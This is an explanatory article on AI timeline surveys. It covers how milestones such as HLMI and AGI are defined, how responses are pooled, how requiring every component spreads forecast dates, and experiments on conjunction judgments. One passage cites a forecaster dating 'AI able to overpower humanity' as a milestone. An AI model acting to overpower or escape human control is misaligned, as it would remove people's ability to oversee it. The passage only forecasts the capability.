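# Conjunctive milestone definitions and disagreement in AI timeline surveys

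## What timeline surveys ask and how they define the milestone

In an AI timeline survey, researchers ask people when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, often called "human-level AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Reaching that level is the milestone. Such surveys go back to 1972, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted 19 of them, with varying definitions. Forecasting platforms collect predicted dates for similar events, and some research groups publish their own predictions.

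Forecast dates can be very far apart. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI" would arrive before 2028. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes this as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports an October 2023 survey that asked 774 published AI researchers about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point at which someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116.

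Part of that gap of nearly ninety years arises because the forecasters are different people, and the later group had seen three more years of progress. But the milestones also differ. Full automation of labor requires machines that can rewire a house and operate on a patient, while white-collar automation does not. Someone pessimistic enough about robotics could give both dates without contradiction. Forecasts decades apart could therefore reflect disagreement about AI, different definitions of the milestone, or both.

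### From answers to a median date

Most surveys ask each respondent for more than one estimate. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) used the fixed-probabilities framing, asking for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability that the milestone would exist. Respondents could instead check a box marked "never". In the fixed-years framing, researchers name the years, typically 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and respondents give the probabilities. In both framings, the three answers are points on the respondent's cumulative curve, which shows the probability that the milestone arrives by each year. The respondent's median date is the year the curve crosses 50%.

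Analysts take two more steps to turn hundreds of such triples into one headline year, and Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that these steps involve a number of judgment calls. First, the analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, usually a gamma distribution, which starts at zero today and climbs toward 100%. A shape and a scale parameter determine each curve, and the analysts choose the values that minimize the total squared error at the three points.

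Then they pool the curves. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reports the first survey in the series that later produced the 2116 date, took the average year by year:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to the milestone arriving by year t, and the survey's median date is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median shape and median scale across respondents and drew the single curve they define. Outliers affect this curve less than F(t), and it came out steeper.

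A gamma curve always rises to 100%, so it cannot represent a respondent who thinks the milestone may never come, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Müller and Bostrom offered a "never" option, but their averages exclude those answers. The choice of average also matters among respondents who named a year, because they could choose years as late as 5000. If five respondents name 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2500, the median is 2040 and the mean is 2133.

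A pooled curve can be wide because respondents are individually unsure or because they disagree with each other. If every respondent gives 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100, they agree completely, and the curve is wide only because each of them is very unsure. The curve is also wide if half the respondents are certain of 2030 and the other half are certain of 2100, but then all of the spread comes from disagreement. The variance of an averaged curve equals the average of the individual variances, which measures respondents' own uncertainty, plus the variance of their mean dates, which measures their disagreement.

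The confidence interval around a pooled curve measures neither of these, only how precisely the sample estimates the average view. The interval was narrower in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 one, but Grace and colleagues warn that this is because the sample was larger (2,778 people against 738), not because respondents' predictions converged.

### How the wording changed

According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), AI timeline surveys began with the AI researcher Donald Michie, who polled people attending a lecture series in London in 1972. He asked how many years would pass before "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Respondents had to decide for themselves what such intelligence includes. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of the field, the organizers asked for the earliest date at which machines could "simulate learning and every other aspect of human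 intelligence". That wording, including the word "every", echoes the 1955 proposal for the field's founding workshop, which conjectured that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence".

At a 2009 conference on AGI, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel instead asked about three abilities, according to Müller and Bostrom: passing a Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's), passing a third-grade school exam, and doing research at Nobel Prize level. Two years later, Sandberg and Bostrom went back to a single phrase, "human-level machine intelligence".

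Müller and Bostrom, who surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, avoided the term "human-level" because they found that it provoked resistance. They also avoided established terms such as "singularity" and AGI, which they feared would tie the questionnaire to one camp. Instead, they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and defined it by behavior, as a machine that can do "most human professions" at least as well as "a typical human". One expert still replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later recognized that they had also not specified "most", or whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. The two can differ widely because a few occupations, such as driving and shop work, employ a great many people. A machine might therefore be able to do the jobs of most workers but fail at most professions.

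Toby Walsh kept that definition for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Grace, Salvatier and colleagues kept the name HLMI but defined it as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition replaces "most" with "every" and professions with tasks, requires machines to beat human workers rather than match a typical human, and adds a price condition. Grace and colleagues call their version more demanding and note that surveys with weaker definitions should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates. Yet in the same paper they describe Walsh's question as "almost identical to ours", although it used the weaker definition under the same abbreviation.

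Some respondents got the question about occupations, FAOL, instead. In the 2023 wording of both questions, respondents had to ignore aspects of the work in which being human is itself an advantage (the survey's example is serving on a jury) and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

For their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues relaxed the required share of tasks again, so that machines must collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks "better than the median human paid to do that task". They call this *human*-level machine intelligence. They also asked people recontacted from the 2016 survey the older question about *high*-level machine intelligence, so HLMI stands for two milestones in their paper.

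Forecasters also borrow definitions from company documents. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) adopt a similar definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, but acknowledge that it doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means. OpenAI's more recent statement of its aims, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), repeats the mission of making AGI benefit humanity but does not define AGI.

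| Definition | What machines must do | On what share | How well | At what cost | Does physical work count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, HLMI | Human professions | "Most", unspecified | At least as well as a typical human | No condition | Not mentioned; "most" could leave much of it out |
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | Tasks | Every one | Better than human workers | More cheaply than human workers | Yes, since every task counts |
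| Grace and colleagues, FAOL | Occupations | Every one | Better than human workers | More cheaply than human workers | Yes, since every occupation counts |
| Zhang and colleagues, human-level machine intelligence | Economically relevant tasks | More than 90% | Better than the median person paid for the task | No condition | Yes where economically relevant, but just under a tenth of tasks may be missing |
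| OpenAI charter, AGI | Economically valuable work | "Most", unspecified | Better than humans | No condition | Not mentioned |
| Lifland and colleagues, top-expert-dominating AI | Tasks, glossed as white-collar work | "Virtually all" | Better than top human experts | No condition | Not on the white-collar reading |

These definitions cannot all be ranked from easiest to hardest, though some imply others. If machines do every task better than human workers, they can surely do most professions as well as a typical human, so nobody should date Grace's HLMI earlier than Müller and Bostrom's. But neither top-expert-dominating AI nor full automation of labor implies the other, because the first sets a higher bar for quality while the second includes manual work and price. A machine that does a surveyor's job superbly at ten times the surveyor's wage passes Zhang's test for that work but fails Grace's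 on price alone.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that a forecast might date: the first existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and its first measurable effects on society. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first and economists the third, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major impact on jobs before 2045 may both be right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists other meanings of "timelines", including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Specialists also lose track of these distinctions. Sarma and colleagues, for example, write that full automation of labor requires economic deployment, which the survey's instructions were to disregard.

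### Conjunctive milestones

A conjunctive milestone is one that machines reach only when they meet all of several conditions. Each condition is a component, and its threshold is how well, how cheaply or on what share of tasks a system must perform to meet it. Grace's HLMI is conjunctive in the strictest sense, though its definition is one short sentence. Its "every task" includes thousands of tasks that nobody listed, as well as folding laundry, wiring a house, proving publishable theorems and writing a bestselling novel, which the same survey also covered separately. Machines must meet both a quality and a price threshold on each task, so 1,000 tasks make 2,000 conditions, and failing any one of them is enough to delay the milestone.

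A milestone that covers "all occupations" also covers the many tasks within each occupation. For example, a nurse draws blood, reads charts, lifts patients and notices when something is wrong, so a machine that can do only three of these has not automated nursing.

"Most" and "more than 90%" are looser because no single task is indispensable. Out of 1,000 tasks, though, Zhang's definition still requires at least 901 to be in place at the same time. Respondents must also decide which tasks may be missing. Someone who assumes that the missing tenth is manual work pictures a different event from someone who assumes that it is scientific research. It is also unclear whether to count the tenth by types of task, hours worked or wages paid.

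Respondents have little time to settle any of this. The whole 2016 questionnaire, including the HLMI question, took about twelve minutes. Readers also can't tell from the year a respondent entered which components the respondent had in mind.

### Two sources of disagreement

Definitional disagreement is a difference in dates that arises because people use different components or thresholds. Capability disagreement is a difference in the dates people give for the same component at the same threshold.

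People can disagree about whether AGI already exists even if they agree on every test score. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither specified a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and no generally accepted test exists. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, found researchers on both sides of the question. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, which were general though barely articulate. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks that a truly intelligent system should not need the entire internet to learn.

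Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions cause some of the disagreement between forecasts but not all of it, since people with similar training who look at the same data in the same organization often reach very different conclusions. The forecast dates alone are not enough to determine how much of the disagreement comes from definitions, as a hypothetical example shows.

Ana says that AGI will arrive in 2032, and Ben says 2055. Suppose that their definitions can include only three components (office work, original research and home repair) and that each of them treats their own dates as certain. They may agree on every component, expecting AI to become capable of office work in 2029, research in 2032 and home repair in 2055. Ana's definition of AGI requires only office work and research, while Ben's also requires home repair. The 23-year gap then comes entirely from their definitions,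 and no new evidence about robots would change Ana's answer.

Or they may both require all three components and agree on when AI will be able to do office work and research, but Ana expects it to be able to do home repair in 2031. The whole gap between their forecasts is then capability disagreement about home repair.

In the mixed case, Ana and Ben differ on both the definition and the forecast. Ana leaves home repair out of her definition of AGI and expects AI to manage it in 2040, while Ben includes it and expects it in 2055. If both use Ben's definition, Ana's date for AGI moves to 2040, so 15 years of the gap come from disagreement about capabilities and 8 from the definition. If both use Ana's definition, Ben's date moves to 2032, so the whole 23-year gap appears to come from the definition. Anyone who reports how much of a gap is "only semantics" therefore has to say whose definition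 they held fixed. A survey that asked only about AGI would have recorded the same two answers, 2032 and 2055, in all three cases.

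## How requiring every component changes the spread of dates

A conjunctive milestone arrives when its last component does. If T₁ is the date of one component, T₂ the date of another and so on up to Tₙ, the date of the milestone is the latest of them:

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

This is why Ben, in the earlier example, dates AGI to 2055, the year he expects home repair. His dates for office work and research make no difference as long as they fall before then. If he moved his date for office work from 2029 to 2045, he would still date AGI to 2055. It also follows that nobody can consistently date a conjunctive milestone earlier than they date any of its components.

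Requiring every component can hide disagreement as well as create it. Suppose one forecaster expects office work in 2028 and another expects it in 2038, but both expect home repair in 2055. They differ by ten years on office work, but they would both give 2055 for a milestone that requires the two tasks. When forecasts are fixed dates like these, a survey that asks only about the whole milestone captures only differences in the date each person gives for the component they expect last.

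When forecasters give probabilities rather than fixed dates, as most do, the other components matter too. The milestone has arrived by year t only if every component has. If the components are independent, meaning that news about one doesn't change the odds of another, the probability that the milestone has arrived by year t is the product of the components' probabilities for that year.

Project managers call this effect merge bias. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, illustrates it with an electrical test and a plumbing test that must both finish before a project is complete. Each has a 60% chance of finishing on time, so the chance that both do is 36%. A third test with the same odds lowers it to 22%. The guidance also describes a Coast Guard ship whose preliminary delivery was already five days behind schedule, with 57 lines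 of work converging on it. A program review two months earlier had identified only one risk, although the schedule had 3,920 activities left.

### Three routes to a wide spread

Forecasters' dates for "AGI" can differ by decades because they use different definitions, read the same definition differently, or agree on the components but disagree about the slowest one.

Differences in definition are the easiest source of disagreement to document. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that found more than seventy definitions of intelligence in the technical literature. It also describes a 2023 dispute over a research team's report of "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. The two sides largely agreed about what the model had done, but disagreed about whether it counted. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of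 the confusion over whether AGI is near to people using different definitions without saying so.

In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey about computer systems that might have experiences of their own, some respondents noted that AGI dates depend on how AGI is defined. They reasoned that companies have an incentive to build systems that broadly outperform humans, but have an incentive to cover almost every task only if that turns out to be the most efficient approach. If it doesn't, the last few components could arrive long after the rest because few would want to pay for them.

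People also choose their own definitions, and their choice may be correlated with their beliefs. In Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI, editor Ajeya Cotra writes that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to have a milder version in mind. This is only her impression, but if it is right, comparing the dates of people who picked their own definitions will exaggerate how much the definitions matter, because those with the easiest definition would have given early dates anyway.

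People can use the same wording for a milestone and still forecast different things. In a January 2026 post, Cotra complains that people read phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" in very different ways. The AI Futures Project had published milestone definitions and a detailed model, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that its members had never settled whether to allow for governments slowing AI down. Their supplementary materials implied that they did, while some members were explicitly assuming the opposite. They then agreed to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible.

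Some members had in effect been forecasting a milestone with an extra component, that no government blocks it, and others had not. These members were co-authors who talked regularly. Survey respondents never meet, so they are much less likely to discover such a difference.

Forecasters can also be decades apart on one written definition without misunderstanding it. In 2023, Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil compared their views in a written dialogue called *AI Timelines*. All three estimated when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Cotra suspected that Kokotajlo generally preferred to focus on a weaker endpoint. She thought that the shared question removed most of this difference but that it was hard to remove completely.

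Part of the dispute between Cotra and Erdil was about transfer learning, the ability to apply what is learned in one setting to another. Neither expected it to improve much over the next few years. Erdil saw this as a major reason why AI would not speed up the economy or AI research very much. Cotra thought that AI could probably speed up AI research anyway, after direct training on that kind of work. Their disagreement about how much depends on transfer learning is still about AI capabilities rather than the definition of the milestone, which did not mention transfer learning.

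Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about robots in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion of "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems that, together with their factories, mines and robots, could keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra thinks such AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts his median at 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens. By Cotra's account, Lee had said he wouldn't be surprised if the necessary cognitive abilities existed within 10 years. His doubts are mainly about robots' bodies. They lack anything like the human hand, they break down, and he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable machines. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their "brains", so better AI would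 make existing bodies useful.

Adding a required component can push the milestone back. Lee's chance of "never" is the extreme case, because if one required component never arrives, neither does the milestone, however early the others come. Cotra points out that very capable AI might skip humanoid robots and design tiny self-replicating machines that draw on biology. A component that AI could meet in either of two ways arrives at the earlier of the two dates, so extra routes to a component can bring the milestone forward.

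In the same conversation, Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which an AI runs a society and people wearing cameras and earpieces supply the manual labor. Lee said this would be possible a decade or more before the full version, though he thought it would take tens of millions of people rather than the thousand she had proposed. By his estimate, then, removing most of the robotics requirement brings the date forward by at least ten years. Because both dates are Lee's, the gap comes from the change in definition rather than from a disagreement with Cotra.

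Sarma and colleagues emphasize beliefs, tracing disagreement about timelines to three "cruxes", questions whose answers lead to different dates: capability, diffusion and takeoff. They see capability as arguably the central crux. The question is whether today's architectures are learning something general or whether their failures on unfamiliar problems point to a deeper limit. Diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, causes disagreement about capability only between people whose milestones both require deployment.

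### How more components stretch a gap

Even with a fixed definition, the number of components affects how far apart two forecasters end up. A simple model makes the size of the effect visible. Suppose that the waiting time for each component follows an exponential distribution with a mean of m years. In this distribution, the chance that the component arrives in the next year, if it hasn't already, is always the same. The probability that it has arrived by year t is

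1 − e^(−t/m)

If the milestone needs n such components and they are independent, the probability that all of them have arrived is

(1 − e^(−t/m))ⁿ

To find the median, set this equal to 0.5. Taking the nth root of both sides gives 1 − e^(−t/m) = 0.5^(1/n), and solving for t gives

median = −m ln(1 − 0.5^(1/n))

Two hypothetical forecasters, Mia and Karl, agree on the components, but Mia expects each one to take 10 years on average and Karl expects 15. The gaps in the table come from unrounded figures.

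| Components required | Mia's median (years) | Karl's median (years) | Gap (years) | Mia's chance by year 10 | Karl's chance by year 10 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 10.4 | 3.5 | 63% | 49% | 15 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 18.4 | 6.1 | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| 5 | 20.4 | 30.7 | 10.2 | 10% | 3% | 7 |
| 10 | 27.0 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 1% | 0.1% | 1 |

Their dates are 3.5 years apart when the definition has one component and 13.5 years apart when it has ten, although neither has changed their mind about any component. Both use the same definition, so the whole gap comes from their disagreement about capabilities, but requiring ten components makes it almost four times as large.

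Karl's median is 1.5 times Mia's in every row, because m multiplies the rest of the formula. The gap in years widens with more components because Mia and Karl disagree about the pace of progress, and a longer list means a longer wait over which that disagreement builds up. If Karl instead expected each component to arrive exactly five years after Mia's date for it, the latest component would also be five years later, and the gap would stay at five years however many components the milestone had.

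Requiring all ten components instead of one shrinks the gap between Mia's and Karl's chances of success within ten years from 15 points to about 1, because both consider ten components in ten years very unlikely. By year 40, the same requirement widens the gap. Mia gives a single component a 98% chance and Karl gives it 93%, a gap of 5 points. For all ten components, their chances are 83% and 49%, a gap of 34 points. A researcher who used the fixed-years framing could therefore report that conjunctive milestones reduce disagreement or increase it, depending on the year in the question. In the fixed-probabilities framing, their dates would move further apart.

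The table also shows that the median for the whole can be much later than the median for any part. Mia gives each component a 50% chance by year 6.9, yet her median for all ten is year 27. With ten independent components, the chance that all are complete by year 6.9 is only about one in a thousand. The same thing happens if one component is clearly the slowest. If a forecaster gives robotics a 50% chance by 2040 and research an 80% chance by then, and the two are independent, the chance of both is only 40%, so the median for the pair is later than 2040. The latest component median is therefore the earliest possible median for the whole, and the true one is often later.

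For large n, every tenfold increase in the number of components adds about 2.3 × m to the median, or 23 years for Mia and 35 for Karl. With 1,000 independent tasks, their medians would be 73 and 109 years. Few people would accept that calculation for "every task", since a machine that can do 999 of the tasks probably didn't gain each ability independently.

### Components that arrive together

These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. In GAO's example, the chance of finishing on time is 36% if the two tests are independent. If the same crew did both tests and either kept to schedule on both or fell behind on both, the chance would be 60%. At the other extreme, if time spent on one test always came at the expense of the other, the chance could fall as low as 20%.

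AI components probably tend to arrive together, because one advance in training or hardware can improve many abilities at once. Suppose Mia gives a 50% chance that a single advance will deliver all ten components together and a 50% chance that they will arrive independently. Her forecast for each component stays the same, but her median for the whole milestone falls from 27 years to 18. If Karl reasons the same way, his falls from 40.6 to 27, and the gap between them shrinks from 13.5 years to 9. If both are sure that the components will arrive together, their forecasts for the milestone are the same as for a single component, and the gap returns to 3.5 years.

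Kokotajlo is close to that extreme. In the comments on *AI Timelines*, he distinguishes four milestones: the remote-work milestone used in the dialogue, AI that could do 99% of all the tasks people did in 2023, AI that has actually taken over those tasks, and AI able to overpower humanity. His best guess was that remote work would come first, then the ability to overpower humanity, then the ability to do all tasks, with all three in the same year and possibly the same month. He expected only actual automation to take longer. Someone with these beliefs can switch between three different definitions and hardly change the date. For Lee, who thinks that robots need decades of their own, the same switch could move the date by ten years or more. How much a definition matters depends partly on what a forecaster believes about capabilities.

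Forecasters who build up a probability from a list of steps have to account for correlations between the steps. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies the probabilities of a series of necessary steps. A commenter objected that several of them, such as cheap computation and a huge expansion of chip production, are strongly correlated, so the joint probability must be higher than the product. The reply accepted that they are "massively correlated" but pointed out that each estimate already assumed the earlier steps had succeeded. The essay's 46% estimate for chip production would have been much lower without that assumption.

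The reply is mathematically sound. The probability that two events both happen is always the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first, whether or not they are correlated. It is unclear, though, whether people raise their estimates enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have gone well. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warns against multiplying stage probabilities in this way. He uses the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and put his chance at 2%. Six independent stages at 50% each give about 2%, but a candidate who has survived five of them has shown strengths that probably help with the sixth. Trump won the nomination, though a single case can't prove a 2% forecast wrong.

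The same mistake would bias estimates for a conjunctive AI milestone toward late dates. Someone who estimates ten components separately and combines them as if they were unrelated will get a later date than their own beliefs support, unless they think each component depends on a separate breakthrough.

### Splitting a grid of dates

To find out how much of the spread in dates comes from differences in definitions, a researcher needs each forecaster's date under each definition. The numbers below are invented, and each forecaster treats their dates as certain.

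| Forecaster | Digital work | Research | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2030 | 2036 |
| B | 2029 | 2032 | 2042 |
| C | 2031 | 2036 | 2040 |

The narrow definition of AGI requires only digital work, the middle one adds research, and the wide one adds robotics to both. Every forecaster here expects each added component to arrive later than the ones before it, so under the maximum rule, the date for each definition is the table's date for its last component. Forecaster A dates the narrow milestone to 2028, the middle one to 2030 and the wide one to 2036.

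C gives the latest dates for the narrow and middle definitions, but B gives the latest date for the wide one. Calling either of them the skeptic of the group makes sense only in relation to a specific milestone.

Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method also used on economists' forecasts, divides the spread into parts. The average of all nine dates falls in late 2033, and the squared distances from that average add up to about 198. Replacing every date with the average for its column and repeating the calculation gives the share due to definitions, about 156, or 79% of the total. Using the average for each row instead gives the share due to forecasters, about 30, or 15%. The remaining 12, or 6%, is interaction, which arises because changing the definition moves some forecasters' dates further than others. For example, adding robotics to the middle definition delays A's date by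 six years, B's by ten and C's by only four.

These shares come from invented numbers and are not evidence about real forecasters. Changing a single date can change them substantially. If C expected robotics in 2070 instead of 2040, definitions would account for about 50% of the spread, forecasters for 25% and interaction for 25%. The choice of definitions matters just as much. If the researcher had not asked about the wide definition, the original dates for the other two would give definitions 42% and forecasters 53%, even though nobody's beliefs had changed. Any claim that "most" disagreement about AGI is definitional therefore applies only to the particular people and definitions studied.

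Analysis of variance describes the whole group. For a gap between two people, the split depends on whose definition one holds fixed, as it did for Ana and Ben. A's date on the narrow definition is 14 years earlier than B's date on the wide one. With the wide definition held fixed, 8 of those years come from the definitions and 6 from disagreement about capabilities. With the narrow definition held fixed, the split is 13 and 1. The results differ by 5 years because A expects robotics to trail digital work by 8 years and B expects 13. Averaging them gives 10.5 and 3.5 years, but that is a convention, and it leaves out the most informative thing about the pair, which is their disagreement over how far robotics lags.

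Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two members of the AI Futures Project, have published forecasts that fill a small grid of this kind. Both have dated Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, and top-expert-dominating AI, a broader milestone that includes coding. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their January 2026 medians for the broader milestone, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives their medians for Automated Coder at that time.

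| Forecaster | Automated Coder | Top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland were a little over two years apart on coding and about four years apart on the broader milestone. Kokotajlo's date for coding is about five years before Lifland's date for the broader milestone. Changing the milestone accounts for about one of those years using Kokotajlo's forecasts, or about three using Lifland's. The pattern matches the invented grid, but these are only two people, who work together and use the same model, so their forecasts are an illustration and not an estimate of how forecasters in general behave.

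Their later revisions reflect changed beliefs, since the definition stayed the same. By the next quarterly update, their medians for coding had moved to mid 2028 and mid 2030, and both had brought the broader milestone forward by about a year and a half, so the gaps between them barely changed. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave a 50% chance that AI could replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues report, the whole group thought this would probably happen in 2027. Both forecasts assumed no deliberate slowdown. The main reason for the change was an estimate from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

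### The data that would separate the two sources

Most surveys ask each respondent one question, which respondents often interpret in their own way, so only one cell in each person's row is filled. A larger sample of the same kind would not help, because it would add more rows with one filled cell each.

One remedy is to ask the same people for a date under each of several definitions. Researchers can then see how far each person's date moves when the definition changes, and whether some people's dates move further than others'. But respondents who see the definitions side by side may adjust their answers to look consistent, or may exaggerate a difference because the survey drew their attention to it.

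Alternatively, a survey can randomly assign each person one definition. In the invented grid, the true average difference between the narrow and wide definitions is 10 years. If one of the three forecasters gets the narrow definition and another gets the wide one, the difference between their dates can range from 5 to 14 years, depending on who gets which, but it averages exactly 10 across all six possible assignments. With hundreds of respondents, these chance differences mostly cancel out. But if forecasters choose their own definitions and A, who is the earliest on every component, always chooses the narrow one, the difference can only be 12 or 14 years, and adding more similar respondents would not correct it.

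Random assignment recovers the average effect of a change in wording, but it can't show how much the same change would shift a particular person's forecast. Neither design shows what respondents add to a definition or leave out of it without saying so. To find out, researchers would have to ask respondents which components they counted and when they expect each one.

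## Laboratory experiments on judging wholes and their parts

Two groups could give different dates for a milestone even if they counted the same components and held the same beliefs about each one. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people's estimates depend on whether a question names an event as a whole or lists its parts. In many of these experiments, separate groups see different descriptions of the same event, so differences in definitions or beliefs can't explain the gap between their answers.

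### Why conjunctions seem too likely

In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) had people choose between gambles on a single event and on a series of events. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the bets. One paid out if the player drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another paid out if the player drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although that bet wins only about 48% of the time, compared with 50% for the single draw. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, although that bet wins about 52% of the time.

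People seem to start from the chance of one draw, 90% or 10%, and adjust it too little. They therefore overestimate the probability of conjunctions, where everything has to happen, and underestimate the probability of disjunctions, where any one of several things is enough.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of seven independent components a 90% chance of being met by 2045. The chance of all seven is 48%, so the forecaster's own beliefs put the median just after 2045. If the forecaster overestimates the chance of all seven, as Bar-Hillel's subjects would, the median they report will be too early. If AI could meet a component by several routes, the error runs the other way, because people will underestimate the chance that at least one works.

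People misjudged a calculation in Bar-Hillel's bets, but people can also break a simpler rule, that "A and B" is never more probable than B alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a woman named Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second option. When another group chose which of the two to bet $10 on, 56% made the same error.

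Tversky and Kahneman attribute the error to people judging how well a description fits Linda instead of how probable it is. When they left out the character sketch and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the rule. A causal link between two events can lead to the same error. Of 115 students, 58% thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age was that of a second, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29%.

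They also asked 115 participants at a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, about events in 1983. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The geometric mean of their estimates was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. Their geometric mean was 0.47%, more than three times as high.

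Adding a requirement to a milestone therefore doesn't always make people think it less likely. For example, a survey could ask whether "AI will take over AI research and machines will then be able to do every task by 2040". Respondents might think this more likely than machines doing every task by 2040, even though it requires more, because it includes a cause for the outcome.

### Support theory and unpacking

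Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A, when B is the only alternative, is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Here s(A) and s(B) are the support for the two descriptions. Unpacking an event, which means listing its parts, usually increases its support. In one experiment, people estimated that 58% of deaths were from natural causes. Others estimated the shares from cancer, heart attacks and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%.

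Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same pattern among doctors. They asked 59 physicians at Stanford to assess a case of abdominal pain. Half estimated the probability of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half saw a list that also named appendicitis and two more conditions. They gave these three and the remaining "none of the above" 69% in total, although together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above".

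Forgetting some possibilities is not the only reason that people's estimates for the parts add up to too much. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv the case of a man with a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year, living one to ten years, or living longer. The physicians could not have overlooked a disease, because the outcomes only divided up a span of time, yet the four average estimates added up to 164%. When there were only two outcomes, survival and death in hospital, separate groups of medical students gave estimates that added up to 99%.

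These experiments unpacked disjunctions such as death from natural causes, which can be death from cancer, a heart attack, or something else. A conjunctive milestone requires all of its components, so support theory predicts only indirectly that listing them makes the milestone seem less likely. The alternative, that the milestone has not arrived, is a disjunction, since it is true if AI can't do home repair, or can't do original research, or can't do some other required task. Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking the alternative lowers the judged probability of the event in question.

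Suppose a forecaster has 6 units of support for "machines will be able to do every task by 2040" and 4 for "they won't". The judged probability is 6/10, or 60%, so the median is before 2040. If a list of possible gaps in machines' abilities raises the support for "they won't" to 9, the probability falls to 6/15, or 40%, and the median moves past 2040. This can happen without the forecaster changing any belief about home repair or research, because the list makes the ways of falling short easier to think of.

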